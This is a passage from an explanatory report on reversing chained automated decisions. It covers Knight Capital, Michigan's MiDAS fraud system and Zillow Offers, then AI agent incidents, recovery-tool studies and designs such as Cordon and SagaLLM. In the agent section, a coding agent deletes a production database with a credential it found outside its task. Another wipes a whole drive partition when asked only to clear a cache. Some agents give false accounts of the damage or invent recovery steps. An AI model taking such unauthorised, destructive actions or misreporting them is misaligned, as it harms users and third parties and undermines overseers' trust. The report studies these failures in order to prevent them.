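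A correction reaches the model as a message, so it can fail the same way Yue's orders to stop did. When the agent is about to make a commitment, it is safer to pause the run through the harness, then send the correction, and let the agent continue only after someone has checked the draft.

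## What happened when institutions had to reverse chained automated decisions?

In three well-known cases, in the stock market, a state unemployment office and the housing market, people overrode a chain of automated decisions only after it had produced thousands of commitments. Only Zillow, the house buyer, relied on machine learning. The other two systems followed fixed rules, but their operators also had to find, stop and reverse connected decisions.

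### Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unwanted trades

Knight Capital Americas was a US stockbroker that handled about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

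The software, called SMARS, took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent order. It did this by fixed rules, without AI. The error took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded. Nobody tested Power Peg afterwards, and it no longer knew when to stop.
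3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a marker on orders that had once activated Power Peg.
4. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.
5. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders, however many shares it had already traded.

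Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. Each decision to send another child order should have depended on the results of the earlier ones, but it did not.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and had to buy them.

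Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half to notice the problem before the market opened, about twice as long as the unwanted trading lasted. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for early trading triggered the emails, but the underlying cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

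Very soon after the market opened, senior staff saw that something was wrong. Large positions were building up in an internal account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. Trades from several sources ended up in that account, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account passed that limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

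Technicians then searched for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This was in effect a rollback, but it made matters worse because those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

Knight's technicians would have done better to disconnect SMARS first and look for the cause afterwards. That would also have interrupted legitimate orders, since SMARS handled at least one percent of US share trading. A technician might well hesitate to do it without instructions, and Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

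Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when their losses passed a set limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

Each of Knight's trades was a contract with someone outside the company. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved the most. Knight had to offset the remaining trades by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. It lost more than $460 million, about 7 percent of the value of the positions.

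The unwanted orders had also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Other investors gained or lost money by trading at those prices during the 45 minutes, and Knight's later trades did not reverse those gains and losses.

Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within a week, and its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in a case the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the market.

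### MiDAS: automated findings of fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran for much longer before anyone stopped it. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began to use it in October 2013 to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, the judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied "logic trees", which are branching sets of fixed rules, and the agency had written the rules itself. A typical case went as follows:

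1. MiDAS compared a person's benefit claims with the wages that employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14.
3. If no reply came in time, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person said that the mistake was unintentional.
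4. MiDAS sent out notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, with a penalty of up to four times the overpaid amount.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then arranged for the seizure of tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps themselves, but they applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if a questionnaire went unanswered. Involving a person therefore did not necessarily add any judgement.

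Many mismatches came from averaging. When the agency did not know what someone had earned each week, it spread the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging assigns $400 to every week, so the person appears to have hidden nine weeks of work. The file of Khadija Cole, who later sued, showed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. Real wages are rarely so regular, but the later steps treated the estimate as fact.

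### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Some people objected to the design early on. CSG, a consulting company on the project, had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review, although it also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* cites testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit. Geskey said he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice.

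According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in April 2015. The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings that August, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings, which she disputed. The department formally found in November that the practice had broken federal rules.

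Switching off the automatic findings left the existing ones valid, and the agency kept collecting the debts. It took money from the wages and tax refunds of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, until July 2016, almost a year after the switch-off. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpaid benefits, had no power to halt collection. If callers had questions about the finding or an appeal, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The state later agreed to suspend collection and review the findings in a settlement of another lawsuit.

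### Deadlines that made errors final

The agency's notices did not mention that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason. Many people also learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had passed. Some had moved, and others no longer checked their online accounts because they had stopped claiming benefits. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in April 2016 that inadequate notices in 2014 had kept people from appealing in time.

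Even a timely appeal did not always prevent a seizure. The lead plaintiff in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) gave this account of his case, which the court accepted for the purpose of its ruling:

- In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time.
- The office that arranges hearings sent his case back to the agency.
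- In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency seized his tax refund.
- In September 2015, it reviewed the information he had sent, declared its findings "null and void", and later returned the money.

Another plaintiff, Teddy Broe, wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain that he had not seen its messages. The agency seized his tax refunds in May and rejected his appeal as late. It reconsidered, decided in his favour in November, and returned his money.

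Both men recovered their money because they objected and the agency eventually looked at their evidence. But the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 4,955 fraud cases that ended through appeals and 62,784 in which nobody appealed. Appeals settled only about 7 percent of these cases, and the state had to reopen the rest itself.

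### How many of the findings were wrong?

News reports often give an error rate of 93 percent, which comes from an earlier review of the computer's findings. The Associated Press (2017) says that review became public in December 2016. The state's final review covered more cases and found a lower rate.

| Fraud findings examined | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed | 92% reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back | State audit, in FOX 17 |
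| Findings by the computer, in the earlier review | 93% wrong | Associated Press |
| 40,195 findings by the computer, without an appeal | 85% reversed | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 22,589 findings that also involved an investigator, without an appeal | 44% reversed | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |

The 85 percent figure is the best estimate for fully automated findings, because the review covered every case in which nobody had appealed. Appeals give a less reliable estimate because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, and a judge who sends a case back has not necessarily found the person innocent. In total, the final review reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent.

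Human involvement may not explain why the reversal rate was roughly half as high for cases with an investigator. The software referred only some cases to investigators, and these may have been stronger or more complicated. A reversal rate of 44 percent is also very high for a decision that accuses someone of fraud.

According to the state, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could not determine intent, even though intent decided whether an overpayment led to a penalty.

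### What the reversal involved

The state did not finish reviewing the system's 22 months of findings until August 2017, two years after the stop. Employees had to reopen each case and often had to look for information that the agency had never collected.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains why the agency had reversed 6,872 findings by May of that year in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of these reversals, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Missing information therefore favoured the claimant, whereas MiDAS had treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.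 In another 15 percent of reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant. In 7.5 percent, it had received the relevant information after the original decision but had not used it.

Refunds were the easy part of reversing the decisions. In that group, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093, about $800 per case. In many of the others, it had never collected any of the penalty, so it could cancel the debt. The state put refunds for all cases at more than $20.8 million.

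But people had made decisions because of the debts in the meantime. Three of the five people who brought the federal lawsuit filed for bankruptcy between September and December 2016. One was Patti Jo Cahoo. The agency had demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The bankruptcy court released her from her debts in January 2017, and the agency issued a new decision in her fraud case about three weeks later. Refunds could not undo the three bankruptcies, though each may also have had other causes.

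The bankruptcies also led to further decisions. The agency's bankruptcy unit prepared files for the state's lawyers, who could oppose the cancellation of a debt, but the unit had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding behind the debt was valid. In spring 2017, while the review of old findings was still under way, Cole and Mendyk both signed agreements admitting fraud. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages but maintained that it was a mistake. Clearing either woman's name later would have meant dealing with her signed admission as well as the original finding.

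The agency repeated one of the original errors during the reversal. When it reconsidered Mendyk's case in October 2016, it posted the new decision to her, and the letter came back undelivered, as its letters had been doing since 2014.

### Compensation for the rest

Bauserman had his money back by the time his lawsuit was properly under way, so the dispute was about harm the refund had not repaired. The state argued that people in his position already had other remedies. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could claim damages for due process violations because no other adequate remedy existed.

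The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, with payments for economic loss and hardship. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), although MiDAS had accused tens of thousands. That averages $6,250 each before any legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer said all the recipients would get more than they had lost, and those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would get substantially more.

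Another deadline helps explain why the group was so small. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people had to act within six months of losing their property, which excluded one of the three named plaintiffs. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge who approved the settlement congratulated the lawyers on a full recovery for everyone they could represent "given the limitations" the higher court had set. The federal lawsuit brought plaintiffs less. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarises an appeal ruling for the agency's supervisors, made because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

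Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much reversal can cost on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used averaging rules similar to Michigan's to claim back welfare payments. It spread people's yearly income evenly over two-week periods and treated any difference from what they had reported as a possible debt. In 2020, the government agreed to refund about A$720 million for some 470,000 debts, and it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. A royal commission then uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two compensation payments together equal more than 80 percent of the original refunds.

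### Zillow Offers: houses bought on a forecast

Zillow runs a US website where people can look up a house's estimated value. In 2018, it also began buying houses, under the name Zillow Offers, to renovate and resell within months. A machine-learning model estimated each house's value, and from early 2021 that estimate could serve as the opening cash offer in some cities. If the owner was interested, an inspection, purchase contract, renovation and resale followed. AI played a larger part here than in the other two cases, but people inspected the houses, and managers decided how fast the business should grow.

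To make a profit, Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for several months later. In the second half of 2021, US house prices rose more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many houses than it now expected to sell them for. It stopped signing new purchase contracts in October and at first blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November, it told shareholders that it would close its house-buying business.

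At the end of September, Zillow owned about 9,800 houses and was under contract to buy about 8,200 more. It went ahead with those purchases, so it kept buying houses after it had decided to stop. Zillow reduced the recorded value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one it owned. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the last quarter of the year, mostly on houses it had yet to buy.

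Zillow could perhaps have paid to get out of some of these contracts. But many sellers had presumably made plans to move, and some may have agreed to buy another house. As with the retailer's supplier, canceling would have passed part of the loss to someone who had relied on the contract.

The houses Zillow owned were easier to deal with because it could sell them to any buyer, though the sales took until 2022. The house-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021, including its ordinary running costs, and Zillow announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

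Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. That explains why the company lost money on a typical house, but its total loss also depended on how many houses it bought. Zillow bought about 3,800 in the second quarter of 2021 and about 9,700 in the third, when it sold only about 3,000. If it had kept to the second quarter's pace, it would have had almost 6,000 fewer houses to sell at a loss. Its managers chose to expand that quickly even though renovations were falling behind, and each delay exposed a house to price changes for longer.

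Closing was also Zillow's choice. Opendoor, its largest competitor, bought houses in much the same way and stayed in business, although it lost heavily the following year. Zillow's forecasts were clearly too high for the market of late 2021, but a more cautious company could have made the same errors and lost much less.

### Speed, legal finality and contracts

Each institution had a different main obstacle to overcome:

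| | Knight Capital | MiDAS | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Speed | Legal finality | Contracts with outsiders |
| Time before the stop | 45 minutes | 22 months | Several months of overpriced purchases |
| What continued after the stop | The risk of price changes | Collection of debts | Purchases under contract |
| How the institution reversed the effects | Opposite trades at market prices | Case reviews and refunds | Resale of the houses |
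| What remained | Other investors' gains and losses | Bankruptcies, signed admissions and lost time | The losses on resale |

Speed was decisive only at Knight. People there saw the problem almost immediately but could not find its source before the losses became ruinous, so a limit that stopped orders automatically would have helped far more than a more attentive employee. In Michigan, there was time to question almost any individual finding before the agency seized money. A faster way to stop the system would have been little use to Singleton, who had no authority to use it.

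Legal finality is in one respect the easiest obstacle to remove, because the institution that benefits from a deadline can often waive it. Michigan's agency reopened more than 60,000 cases without needing the consent of the people it had accused. Knight could not cancel a trade without the exchange's agreement, and Zillow could not withdraw from a contract without the seller's agreement or paying to leave. But an institution with the power to reopen its decisions may have little reason to use it. Michigan's agency collected money from its errors, and the people who paid were the least able to stop the chain, whereas Knight and Zillow lost their own money for as long as an error continued.

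## How well does undoing the work of AI agents succeed in practice?

Many of AI agents' mistakes should be easier to reverse than a share purchase or a finding of fraud. An agent that works on files and databases mostly changes data, and anyone with the old data can restore it without asking an exchange or a court. This requires a recent copy that someone can find.

### PocketOS: one command, nine seconds

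PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of a cloud provider, Railway. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this account:

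1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It decided, without asking anyone, to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.
3. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes.
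4. The agent sent a single deletion command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation, and the volume disappeared along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane then asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns and the current conversation, so the "confession" is weak evidence of what went wrong. If the explanation is right, the agent acted consistently on one false assumption, much as the retailer's programs did after the wrong forecast.

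### Two days without the data

Crane noticed the deletion quickly and wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of it. But the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Restoring it got the software running again, but without any of the bookings or customer accounts from those three months. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were.

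Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, the payment service. The data in the restored database was three months old, so it didn't match Stripe's records. Some newer customers no longer had an account at PocketOS, but Stripe was still charging them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, according to Crane, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Cooper and Crane as saying that the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

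So the recovery itself took half an hour, and most of the two days was presumably spent reaching someone who knew a usable copy existed and could access it. It is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane's post quotes an early reply from him but also complains that he had not responded publicly.

The rental companies had been using the three-month-old copy since the deletion, so even a fully recovered database would have lacked any bookings they entered in the meantime. Someone would probably have had to combine the two databases.

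### Why only the dashboard had an undo

Railway's customers can delete a volume through its web dashboard or have a program send a command to its programming interface (API). Until August 2025, every deletion was final. Railway then introduced a 48-hour grace period, during which a customer could restore a deleted volume with one click (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). The grace period did not apply to deletions through the API.

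In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the API had always carried out any valid command immediately, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked the delay. As a result, people could undo a deletion but programs could not, even though people are more likely to hesitate before deleting something.

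Railway already knew about this gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same command and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether Railway could recover it from any backup of its own. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, Railway gave a similar answer to davidmreed, who had lost a volume through an automated configuration tool. Neither customer mentioned an AI agent.

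PocketOS may therefore have been unusually lucky. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site for events such as a hardware failure. He does not explain why these could not have helped the earlier customers. Perhaps the backups did not cover their volumes, or support staff could not use them for a customer's own mistake. Crane's post had also drawn more than 6.8 million views within days, unlike the other two requests.

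Crane and Railway disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so the command destroyed both. Abdelwahab says that the command made the backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard. Neither specifies which copy Railway used for the recovery. The difference did not matter in practice to Crane, who could not see the backups on Friday.

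Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gave complete control. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but that the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists concern where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do. A token confined to the staging environment should have prevented this deletion, but one created to manage the live system's domains might still have allowed it.

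### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to clarify what each token can do. According to its current documentation, a command for deleting single files from a volume now will not run for an AI agent, so a person has to run it.

The delay would have spared PocketOS almost all of its trouble, since Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. It helps less when people take longer to notice. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody opens the database over the weekend, the delay ends on Sunday evening, and the staff discover the loss on Monday. Railway's guide to backups still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and it recommends exporting the data separately for that case.

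### When no copy is left

In another case, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear the cache (temporary files) of one project. The agent instead deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin. No cloud provider had a second copy, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents and found 42 in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get any other meaningful remedy. In 22 of the 42, a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and the problem was usually a false statement that nobody could get permanently corrected. For example, Microsoft's Copilot presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it reappeared after three days.

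In the other 20, the system had taken the lead, and someone needed to undo an action. One agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while trying out a booking system's functions. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no connection with the agent or its user, and so could not object before losing the place.

The count of 42 depends on how journalists and users reported the outcome, and early reports can make it look better or worse than it was. Wang and colleagues cite PocketOS's deleted backups as an example of an action that destroyed the means of reversing it. Crane's first post alone would have led a reader to the same conclusion, but Railway had recovered the data weeks before Wang and colleagues collected their incidents.

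It may even be unclear whether AI was involved. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the broadcaster TV4 as blaming human error and a backup that did not work. TV4 denied that an agent had acted independently, which does not quite rule out that AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so the production company can edit the whole season again, but *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere has moved to 2027. Whatever the cause, agents can also cause this kind of loss, where a year of decisions about the source material is lost even though the material survives.

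### Damage to files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked at a larger set of cases. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. In 158 of these, the agent had done confirmed harm, and another 49 demonstrated a way to attack a system through its agent. The researchers examined the consequences in these 207 reports. (The other 83 described weaknesses that had not yet led to anything.)

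| Question | Answers, where known |
|---|---|
| Could the user recover? | Easily: 31%. With substantial effort: 29%. Only in part: 17%. Not at all: 23%. |
| When did the user notice? | At once: 83%. Later: 10%. Never: 8%. |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened: 68%. Recognised the harm and apologised: 21%. Gave a false account: 11%. |

The researchers count both the partial losses (17 percent) and the total losses (23 percent) as unrecoverable, for a total of 40 percent. Each percentage excludes reports that did not contain the answer, so the rows cover different sets of reports. Still, so many users noticed immediately and so many losses were permanent that a quick reaction evidently did not save everyone's files.

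When recovery was easy, it often took a single Git command. But Git covers only the files a user has chosen to track, and 42 percent of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. An agent can also delete Git's own history, which is stored in an ordinary folder beside the files. In the 17 percent of reports that involved leaked secrets, such as passwords, a backup would not have helped. The user has to replace a leaked password, and doing so does not undo the leak.

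The agents' reactions matter because many users will ask the agent to help them recover. In one report, the agent made up the recovery steps. An agent that keeps working after the damage may also overwrite deleted data that a recovery program could otherwise have found on the disk.

The share of users who noticed at once, 83 percent, is probably too high. A missing home folder is hard to overlook, but a user who never notices a change won't report it. The 8 percent who remained unaware appear in the data only because security researchers described their cases, most of which involved secretly copied passwords. The study provides little evidence on whether users would notice an agent writing a wrong but plausible number into a spreadsheet.

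### Recovery tools in real use

PocketOS and the Antigravity user needed copies from outside the agent. Most harnesses also have recovery functions, and *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined how these have worked for real users. It covers 50 systems: 26 harnesses for coding agents, 12 platforms for agents that run over long periods, and 12 research systems. For each system, it looked for public evidence up to 9 November 2026 about eight kinds of recovery function.

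Of the 38 systems in the first two groups, 36 had at least one report of somebody using a recovery function in a real run. The study found 128 such reports. The run recovered fully in 19 of them and partly in 54. The function failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. No research system had any such reports.

| Recovery function | Reports | Full recoveries | What users described |
|---|---|---|---|
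| Resuming from a saved state | 27 | 1 | Some had to delete leftover lock files by hand first, or found their settings missing. |
| Rollback of the agent's work | 15 | 1 | Some lost their own work as well. |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | Some stopped a runaway loop. Others approved the destructive command. |
| Logs of what the agent did | 25 | 7 | Users worked out from the log what to repair. |
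| Retries, automatic checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 | Outcomes varied. |
| Compensation of outside effects | 0 | 0 | No harness offered it. |

(The figure of three full recoveries in the fifth row follows from the other rows and the total.)

Several functions worked as designed, but the user still lost something. A user of the coding agent Aider ran the command to undo a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. Waghmare and Sufi produced the same failure in their tests of old copies. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a user found that "revert" removed the main agent's edits but left those of the agents it had started. A user of Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow always" when a software installation got stuck, and the agent then ran a deletion command over the user's home folders.

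Logs cannot restore anything by themselves, but none of the 25 reports about them describes an outright failure. This may be partly a matter of definition, since a log is of some use if people can read it, while a rollback has to restore every file. The lack of failures also suggests that people often recover by working out what happened and fixing it themselves, much as Crane did with Stripe's records.

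AI agents did most of the coding for this study. Two agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every system separately and agreed on 298 of 400 ratings. In 35 of those 298 cases, both found that someone had used a function in practice but disagreed about how it had turned out. Other agents settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final rating against the evidence, but no second person did so independently. The line between a partial recovery and a failure is therefore less certain than the finding that full recoveries were rare among the reports.

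### Why these are not failure rates

The figure of 14 failures in 15 is not a reliable estimate of how often rollback fails. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users comes from issue pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. People use those pages mainly to report faults, and hardly anyone opens an issue to say that the undo command worked.

User reports can make rollback seem less reliable than it is. Suppose users roll back an agent's work 10,000 times and the rollback fails 100 times. If one in ten users reports a failure and one in a thousand publicly mentions a success, there will be about ten reports of each, and rollback will seem to fail half the time when its actual failure rate is 1%.

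Hapuarachchi's counts are even less suitable for estimating a rate, because the study records one result for each combination of system and function. The 27 reports about saved states come from 27 different systems. Even if a thousand people had successfully resumed their work in one of those systems, they would add at most one report to the total.

The study of damaged files has a similar bias, since 205 of its 290 reports came from GitHub issues. A user who restored a file easily had little reason to report it, so the true share of easy recoveries is probably higher than 31 percent.

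*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such percentages depend on where the reports come from. Of its 487 records, 336 concern generative AI systems that acted by themselves, and 24 percent of these involved actual harm. The share rose to 40 percent when the researchers left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. They conclude that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or the effectiveness of controls.

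To measure the actual success rate, the companies that run harnesses would have to count how often people use a recovery function and how often it works. They could collect these counts fairly easily, but Hapuarachchi found that harness projects seldom publish measurements of their own recovery functions.

The finding that the harnesses lack compensation is firmer, because it depends on what they contain rather than on who complains. Only two of the 38 systems, Langflow and Letta, had anything similar, and both only clean up their own records when a later step fails. The search could have missed an undocumented feature, but it would be of little use to someone who needs it in a hurry. The other harnesses use approvals and sandboxes to try to prevent harmful outside effects, and restore local files if something goes wrong.

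## How can a chain be built so that it can be reversed?

Most harnesses leave compensation to whoever discovers the damage, but a chain's designers can prepare for an override before the first step runs. They can delay commitments, register a compensating action for each step, record which decision used which output, or keep a log for rerunning the chain after a correction.

### Delay the commitments

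Cancelling an order costs nothing if it has not gone out. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this idea to AI agents with a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools:

1. Changes to files go into a private copy. The agent reads from this copy, so its later steps can build on earlier ones, but nobody else sees the changes.
2. Messages, network requests and other outward actions wait in a queue, the "outbox".
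3. Cordon records which earlier results led to each change and each queued action.
4. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all of this together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. It can hold an action until a person approves it.
5. If the work passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the queue. Otherwise, it discards both.

The joint check can catch problems that no single step reveals. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

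Chen and colleagues tested the prototype on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful effect, such as a mass deletion or a leaked secret. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones, such as output filters and sandboxes, prevented it in 14 tasks and detected it afterwards in another five. Cordon prevented it in all 45. This shows that the mechanism can enforce a rule across several steps, but not that the rules cover most real mistakes, because the same researchers wrote both the rules and the tasks.

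The cost depended on how the approval requests were answered:

| Response to approval requests | Mean time per task | Approval requests in 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | 0 |
| Approve all | 31.35 seconds | 45 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 seconds | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 seconds | 40 |

Rejecting a request saved time because the agent stopped earlier. Excluding the waits for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, which implies a wait of roughly 12 seconds per task when every request was approved. A buyer who has to look up last year's sales before approving an order would take longer. On subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

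In 15 trials, discarding the private copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no unwanted changes. Git's restore command left a median of 73 unwanted changes because it skips files that Git does not track.

Cordon can hold back only the effects it can detect. If a plugin changes something through a hidden channel, Cordon must either block the plugin or let it run without being able to undo the change. It also cannot recall a message after releasing it. If the computer crashes while a command is running, a person may have to work out how far the command got.

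In the retailer's chain, the order, the booking and the advertising would wait in the outbox, and the price cut would exist only in the private copy. A buyer could reject all of them together with nothing to undo. But an order for 6,000 units breaks no rule about secrets or permissions, so unless Cordon had a limit on unusual quantities, like the one it used to stop mass deletions, someone would have to notice the number.

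A second difficulty is that many steps need information from outside the chain. The freight agent needs to know when the goods will be ready, but the supplier cannot say while the order is still in the queue. The chain must either wait for a person to release the order or guess the date and continue. Delaying every commitment until the end therefore works best when the chain can finish planning without outside replies.

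### Register a compensation for every step

If a chain has to make commitments before it finishes, its designers can at least decide in advance how to offset each one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of AI agents by pairing each operation *T*ᵢ with a compensating operation *C*ᵢ. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. In the paper's travel example, a failed flight reservation triggers the cancellation of the related hotel and train bookings. The system uses a dependency graph to determine which operations to compensate for.

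A language model drafts a plan and, after a person has checked it, turns it into a program that includes the compensations. The model can choose the wrong compensation or supply the wrong booking number.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move the recovery into ordinary software. RAC records each tool call in a log before and after it runs. If a call fails, it proceeds as follows:

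1. It tries the call again if the fault looks temporary.
2. If that does not help, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
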